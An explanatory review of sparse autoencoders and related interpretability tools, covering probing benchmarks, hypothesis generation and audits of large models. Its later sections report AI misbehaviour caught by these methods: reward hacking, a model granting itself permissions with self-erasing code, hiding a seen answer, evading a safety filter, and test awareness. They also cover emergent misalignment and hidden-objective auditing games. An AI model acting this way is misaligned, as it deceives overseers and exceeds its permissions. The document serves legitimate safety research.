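In a post on the Alignment Forum, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) argued that if dictionaries will one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make it possible to do something that is hard without them. The team wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose to train classifiers that must keep working on unfamiliar data.

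Latents might help when the training data contains a misleading clue. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise harmful requests from data in which every harmless request is a question and every harmful one is an instruction. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and q be 1 for a question, with both 0 otherwise. An ordinary probe will use both clues, for instance with the score h − q, which is 1 for every harmful training example and −1 for every harmless one. On new data, a harmful question and a harmless instruction both score 0, so the probe can't distinguish them. A probe that uses only a latent for h classifies both correctly, but one that uses only a latent for q gets both wrong, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either latent.

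### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and questions. An early version of the data had the same flaw as the example. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the classifiers.

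They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. Other prompts kept their harmful text but included an added instruction that made the request innocent, such as asking how many words the text contains. The unfamiliar test set used different prompt collections, jailbreaks and innocent instructions. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850. The classifiers used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

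The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents did worse, though the best one came close in some dictionaries. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their performance fell more than the ordinary probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries had not been trained on a chat model's own replies, so the team trained them further on such replies to make the comparison fair. This improved the results, but the ordinary probe still did better.

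Part of the gap comes from information missing from the dictionary's reconstructions. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructions instead of the real activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. That probe could use the whole reconstruction, so the drop was not caused by choosing too few latents.

The team could not tell whether the dictionaries had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma has no such concept and the ordinary probe was adding up many related ones. The task also left the dictionaries almost no room to do better than the probe, which scored 0.999.

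### Probing 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how often latents help on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with logistic regression and four other standard methods trained on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations.

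They simulated a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the one that scores best, then tested whether adding latent-based probes to the options raised the practitioner's score on new test data. This guards against the common mistake of trying many dictionaries and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

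Latent-based probes brought no average improvement under any of three difficult conditions that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. Latents seemed more likely to help there, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily learn accidental patterns in the data. In separate experiments, the researchers cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels. Latent-based probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language.

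One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. The probe failed because the latent was narrower than the concept, which no one could have told from the latent's name, "mentions of living rooms".

The most interesting exception involved wrong labels. On a standard grammar dataset, one latent often disagreed with the labels, and many of those sentences really were ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On the sentences where the majority disagreed with the label, the latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents and much more accurate than logistic regression. Over all the sentences, all three methods were about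 equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. Logistic regression had also spotted many of the suspicious sentences.

These results seem to conflict with a 2024 Anthropic report, which found that latents had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. That study took each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they switched to the highest strength on 60 of their tasks, the share on which latents did better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent once the competing probes also used every token, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the prompt.

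### SAEBench

Probing is only one use of a dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 dictionaries of seven types on eight measures. The last column shows which measures Matryoshka autoencoders led on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and roughly 40 to 200 active per token.

| Measure | What it tests | Matryoshka first? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from reconstructions | No |
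| Automated naming | Whether a latent's name predicts its activity | No |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents detect a labelled concept | Yes |
| Absorption | Whether first-letter latents miss words they should cover | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but spares other knowledge | No |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan but keep its language French | Yes |
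| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a profession classifier from relying on gender | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's latents spares the probes for other classes | Yes |

The ranking of methods changes a great deal from row to row. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders, and Matryoshka came only fifth. The original ReLU version reconstructed worst, but with more than 200 active latents it scored best at detecting a concept with a single latent.

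A dictionary's sparsity matters as much as its type. Latents' names tend to be more accurate in sparser dictionaries, but scores on targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL were unexpectedly best with more than 400 active latents per token. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the measures into one score. Some rankings also depend on the language model. For example, Matryoshka's lead in removing spurious correlations disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

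SAEBench is mainly a way to choose between dictionaries. A high-ranking dictionary isn't necessarily the best method for a task, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat dictionaries on several of the tasks.

### A fault of dictionaries or of interpretability?

After these results, the DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as comparing related models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Besides the harmful-intent experiment, they pointed to failures elsewhere, including AxBench, to known faults such as absorption, and to how rarely anyone had found a task where dictionaries clearly beat the alternatives. They still expected dictionaries to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour.

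Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed with part of this reasoning in the comments, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concept.

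Marks thought a fairer test would let people use the latents' names to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks with unfamiliar prompts, using OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the drop that the change of prompts had caused.

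Marks also distinguished between results that count against sparse autoencoders and results that count against interpretability as a whole. Poor reconstruction and absorption are faults of sparse autoencoders. But if a method that involves no interpretation solves the task, he argued, the task never required interpretability, and expectations for the whole field should fall. He included ordinary probes among such methods when people use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they have learned. Barez and colleagues now treat "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at practical safety tasks, as separate from the "ambitious" attempt to understand a model completely.

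Marks thought the most promising use was for concepts that people know but have no data to isolate. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the user believes, and the two could agree on every example people can label. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, he and his colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier without any examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the demonstration less impressive, but maintained that harder cases would not have such an easy solution. Another commenter doubted that such cases would often arise if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

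### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) proposed a different way to reconcile the evidence. They argued that dictionaries lost on tasks where someone had named a concept in advance and wanted to detect, add or remove it, but did well when the task was to find the concepts themselves, such as what makes people click on a headline or which intermediate steps a model goes through when it adds two numbers.

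An "unknown" concept here can be a familiar one whose relevance researchers don't know beforehand. For example, they may not know that surprise attracts clicks. A dictionary gives them thousands of candidate concepts to test.

Latents with low sensitivity can also be useful for discovery, even though they make poor detectors. A researcher can get the idea of surprise from a latent's name, label all the headlines for surprise without using the latent, and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. The latent's misses can't affect the result, although they may cause the researcher to overlook the idea in the first place.

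This explanation came after the results it explains, and Peng and colleagues do not rule out that dictionaries will also become useful for known concepts. The claim that dictionaries are good at discovery needs to be tested separately against simpler methods.

### Generating hypotheses from text

The most direct comparison is in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers. They start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as restaurant reviews and their star ratings. They train a TopK autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, use L1-penalized regression to select the latents that best predict the outcome, and have GPT-4o name them. Each name is a hypothesis, for example that reviews mentioning food safety problems have lower ratings.

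A latent can predict the outcome well while its name does not, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much the naming step can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without some property. They proved that

S(name) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(p, p′)

Here precision and recall measure how well the name matches the latent's activity, p is the share of texts where the latent is inactive, and p′ is the share without the named concept. Suppose a latent is active on a tenth of headlines, and those win 70 percent of their contests for clicks while the others win 48 percent, so S is 0.22. If the name has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.85, the difference in win rate between headlines with and without the named concept could be up to about 0.17 smaller than S, so it is guaranteed to be only about 0.05. A fairly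 accurate name may therefore miss most of a real effect, although the loss will usually be smaller than in this worst case.

They tested the method on news headlines, Yelp reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three competing methods, which included a standard topic model and recent methods based on language models. It also did better at recovering the right answers in artificial tasks where the researchers had chosen those answers. The most informative control skipped the autoencoder and selected entries of the text embeddings directly. Peng and colleagues report that this produced worse hypotheses, so the sparse latents contributed something.

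*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with language models that read the texts themselves. The researchers, who included Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda from the DeepMind team that had reported the negative results, passed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest strength of each of about 65,000 latents. They then looked for latents that were more common in one collection of documents than another. They found, for example, that the chatbot Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. On average, this method found larger differences than language models alone did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost.

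Another test used 990 ordinary texts and ten planted ones with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis. The dictionary method found the planted combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to look for correlations in the same texts, found the combinations in some runs but not in others, depending on the order of the texts. Stronger language models released since then may have narrowed this gap.

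Dictionaries did better on these tasks than in probing, but the results are about text, not about what a model uses. Movva and colleagues did not use a language model's internal activations, and Jiang and colleagues used Llama to read what other models had written. The method has since spread among people who study texts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes its use in social science, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for background factors that the researcher chooses.

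### Results that cross the line

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) challenges the idea that dictionaries are poor at detecting known concepts. It compares ways of recognising AI-written text. The main comparison is between a logistic regression on Gemma Scope latents from four layers of the unmodified Gemma 2 2B and a version of the same model fine-tuned for the task. The table gives F1 scores on familiar data and on three unfamiliar test sets.

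| Classifier | Familiar | Unfamiliar 1 | Unfamiliar 2 | Unfamiliar 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| All latents | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Only latents with accurate names | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and punctuation statistics | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The latents did worse on familiar data but better on all three unfamiliar sets, the result the DeepMind team had hoped for in 2025. However, the main comparison does not include an ordinary probe on the same activations. Fine-tuning may have overfit the model to its training data. If so, any simple classifier on the unmodified model could have the same advantage on unfamiliar data. The earlier probing studies give some reason to expect this.

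Jiang and colleagues also found that latents matched or beat ordinary embeddings at retrieving texts with a property that the user describes in words. In this case, the user knows the concept but has no labelled examples. The usefulness of latents therefore seems to depend less on whether someone can name the concept than on whether they have labelled examples. An ordinary probe is usually the better choice when good examples are available. When they aren't, a language model can often label the texts, but that becomes expensive for large collections or thousands of possible concepts.

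A single project can involve both situations. In the work on AI text detectors, the researchers knew what they wanted to detect but not which clues the detectors were using. The detectors were almost perfect at recognising AI-written peer reviews, which made the researchers suspect that the task was too easy. One of the most influential latents was active on double colons after bold section headings, a pattern that appeared in more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. The dictionary exposed this clue, but the researchers point out that someone still has to decide whether a detector should use it.

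## Use in investigations of large models

A company examining a new model often has no labelled examples of the behaviour that matters most, because nobody has seen it yet. In the earlier comparisons, dictionaries looked most promising in this situation. Anthropic and OpenAI have used them on their own models and published what they found. These findings are more valuable if someone has tested them, and more valuable still if a method that takes less work would have missed them.

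### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a language model and had teams search for it, in what they called an auditing game. The game has a known answer, unlike a real investigation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version in which the target is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The auditor wins by working out the one motivation behind all of them.

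Interpretability tools helped auditors win earlier games by leading them to the training data that had caused the behaviour. For example, if a latent is active whenever the model asks for a tip, an auditor can look up the training documents that activate it most strongly, and these may explain the habit.

Marks reports that semantic search, which finds texts with similar meanings and does not need access to activations, was a good baseline in the game. He took this mostly as evidence about interpretability as a whole, because training data had turned out to be easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. The game does not show that an auditor who has the training data needs a dictionary, although it does show that one can help.

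The auditing game is much harder without the training data. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, auditors without it won less than 3 percent of the time with the older interpretability tools, which included sparse autoencoders trained on general text.

### Latents behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

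To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these and selected the 10 that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. They interpreted these 10 only after selecting them, so the interpretations could not influence the choice. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misbehaviour.

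The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several other latents are active on sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give bad advice, along with the character's other traits.

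The steering results only partly fit this account. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a sarcasm latent did make it less accurate. No single latent reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. For some models, reading the text would also have suggested this account, because reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

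The most useful result is that the toxic persona latent can give early warning of misalignment. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the latent was already much more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts. Misalignment appeared on those prompts at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the same prompts but was more deceptive in other tests.

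Wang and colleagues knew which latent to watch because they had already studied models that were clearly misaligned. To see how they would have done without that knowledge, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered. They acknowledge that their case was fairly easy because the behaviour was known and simple to provoke, and the fine-tuning was short.

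In a follow-up on several models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), researchers classified by hand the latents whose activity had changed most. The majority were unrelated to alignment and tracked things like particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. But the same meaningful groups changed in every model. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusals and empathetic language became less active.

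Researchers can find similar directions without a dictionary by computing persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations with and without instructions to show a trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that these vectors also predict how fine-tuning will change behaviour and can steer that behaviour in both directions. However, the researchers have to think of the trait first. In Wang and colleagues' experience, the dictionary gave them good hypotheses faster than simpler approaches did, but they did not measure this.

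The persona explanation is also disputed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two accounts that involve no persona. In the first, training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others with similar directions. In the second, fine-tuning makes the model follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent in prompts. Steering shows that a latent's direction can produce misbehaviour, but this finding is compatible with all three accounts.

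Comparing two versions of a model requires only the models and a dictionary, so developers elsewhere can try it with open dictionaries such as Qwen-Scope. The comparison relies on one dictionary fitting both versions, which may not be the case after longer fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that crosscoders may work better in that case.

### Predicting a robot's failures

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for similar warning signs in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, and about half the attempts succeeded. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 latents on the model's activations, then used a simple classifier to predict whether each attempt would fail.

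A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore restarted the simulation from saved moments in each attempt to estimate when the robot's chance of success fell to 10 percent or less and stayed there. Before that point, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 with latents and 0.65 with raw activations, a difference well within the margin of error. The table shows the results at three alarm settings.

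| Predicted chance of failure that triggers an alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Some of this may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80 percent of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12 percent of those to put two moka pots on a stove, so a classifier that only detected moka pots would do better than chance. The comparison baseline received no input, so it can't rule this out.

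The dictionary was mainly useful for describing the failures. One latent was strongly active when the robot stalled beside an object without moving it, and 29 of the 30 attempts where this latent scored highest failed. A vision-language model described what happened when such latents became active, and Rogers and colleagues tested the descriptions on new video clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. One description did worse than chance. The researchers didn't change any latents, so the stalling may have caused the latent's activity rather than resulted from it.

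### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used latents to look for misbehaviour in a model still in training. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it had not applied this method at such a scale before. The dictionary came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). An automated system wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept and used the pairs to select latents that matched it. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a selected latent's highest strength was in the top 1 percent of a reference set.

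A threshold like this produces many false alarms. If 50 independent latents each flag 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts will have at least one flag. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying remaining groups.

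The table gives three episodes that this process found and two from Anthropic's internal use of early versions of the model for programming.

| What the model did | Latents that were active | Clues in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the computer for the criteria that would decide its score | Strategic manipulation | The search commands |
| Ran commands through an application finder because its own tools were not enough | Stealthy investigation, security bypass | The commands |
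| Emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them | Guilt and shame over wrongdoing | The plan to empty them |
| Gave itself extra permissions with code that then erased itself | Backdoors, malware, concealment | It called the method "sneaky" |
| Submitted an answer it had seen by accident and hid this | Cheating, avoiding suspicion | It wanted its error range to look "tight but not implausibly tight" |

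All five transcripts contained a visible clue that a careful reader could have noticed. The latents helped in choosing which of a huge number of transcripts to read. The episodes don't show how many of the same transcripts a language model would have flagged by reading the text, and a developer would need that comparison to choose between the two methods.

Latents sometimes provided evidence that the text did not. In the last episode, the model was told not to read certain database records, but it ran an overly broad search and the results included the answer. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, but latents for cheating became active once the answer was visible. Anthropic concludes that the search was probably an accident. That is plausible, but an inactive latent is weak evidence, because even accurately named latents can stay inactive in many of the cases they should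 cover.

An active latent can also be hard to interpret. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model then wrote a version that let the user add the setting later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. Another tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the latents as a sign that the model was getting around a check, not that it judged this to be wrong. The filter also blocked the second version, so the attempt would have failed even without interpretability tools.

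### Testing the latents in Claude

Anthropic also steered the model to see what some of these latents do. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task and searched the memory of a running program for them. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Steering against this latent made the model continue by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, slight steering towards such latents increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

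Anthropic suggests that these latents represent both the forbidden action and its bad connotation. The name "unsafe and risky code" fits both meanings, but no one could have predicted from it which way the model's behaviour would change. A developer who suppressed the latent to make the model safer might also remove part of what makes it refuse.

In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for causes of the model's destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. They tested latents alongside emotion and persona vectors, which are derived from contrasting sets of texts. Only the emotion and persona vectors had reliable effects. Steering towards calm made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

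Latents were least helpful for explaining how training had changed the model. Cheating and overeager actions became more common late in training, but the effects of individual latents often changed over the same period, and changes in their activity didn't clearly match their effects. In some cases, Anthropic found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. Text search had also worked in the auditing game, where the training data also contained the answer.

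### Why successful cases do not add up to coverage

These cases show that investigators can use latents to find real problems, but not how many problems remain. An audit that finds five serious faults would produce much the same report whether the model has six or 600. To estimate the share of faults that an audit misses, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Auditing games are designed to provide such models.

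The Mythos Preview search also had gaps that more reading would not have closed. It used one dictionary at one layer and mostly looked for concepts listed beforehand. The researchers added latents they noticed in suspicious transcripts, but a new kind of misbehaviour could still have activated no latent on the list, or been in the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

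Some people supported sparse autoencoders hoping for what Marks calls "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He thinks they should be disappointed. He had treated dictionaries as a sophisticated kind of clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already. The investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI support his more modest view. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and a developer would run that risk by treating a search that found nothing as proof that the model is safe.

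### Describing activations in words

A newer set of tools replaces the list of latents with sentences. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, uses two modified copies of the model under study:

activation → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → rebuilt activation

The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The structure is that of a sparse autoencoder with text in place of the latents, so nobody has to label latents afterwards.

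The descriptions can be wrong. In one example, the verbalizer mentioned a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and the two copies learn together, so a false phrase can persist if the reconstructor has learned to use it. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

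The tool also takes far more compute than a dictionary because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, which dictionaries can do.

The best evidence that these descriptions help comes from the auditing game. Without access to the training data, auditors with the new tool found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for those without it. Both groups could study the model's behaviour, so the gain must come from the descriptions. But auditors with the tool still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts, even though the model had dozens of visible symptoms.

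Evidence about real models is harder to judge. Developers worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The descriptions indicated such awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions, where Claude never mentioned it. The figure was below 1 percent in real conversations, so the verbalizer does not describe every conversation as a test. But test scenarios often look artificial, and the activations also represent the style of the text. A description such as "constructed scenario" could reflect that style without the model acting on it. Anthropic compared the descriptions with what Claude had written, but not with the guesses of another language model that had read the same transcripts.

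Anthropic built a probe for test awareness in Mythos Preview from pairs of prompts. The probe's readings correlated only weakly with judgements based on the verbalizer's descriptions, so at least one of the two must be a poor measure. The researchers also suppressed directions related to test awareness in an earlier version of the model. They derived these directions from contrasting prompts, not from a dictionary or a verbalizer. With them suppressed, that version became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little. So the model's awareness of tests does affect some of its behaviour, which reading transcripts could not have established.

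Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the analysis of internal activity in its chapter on how reliable the safety assessment is. For the next version, Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that level, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The score covers all the investigator's tools together, with no separate figure for latents. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.
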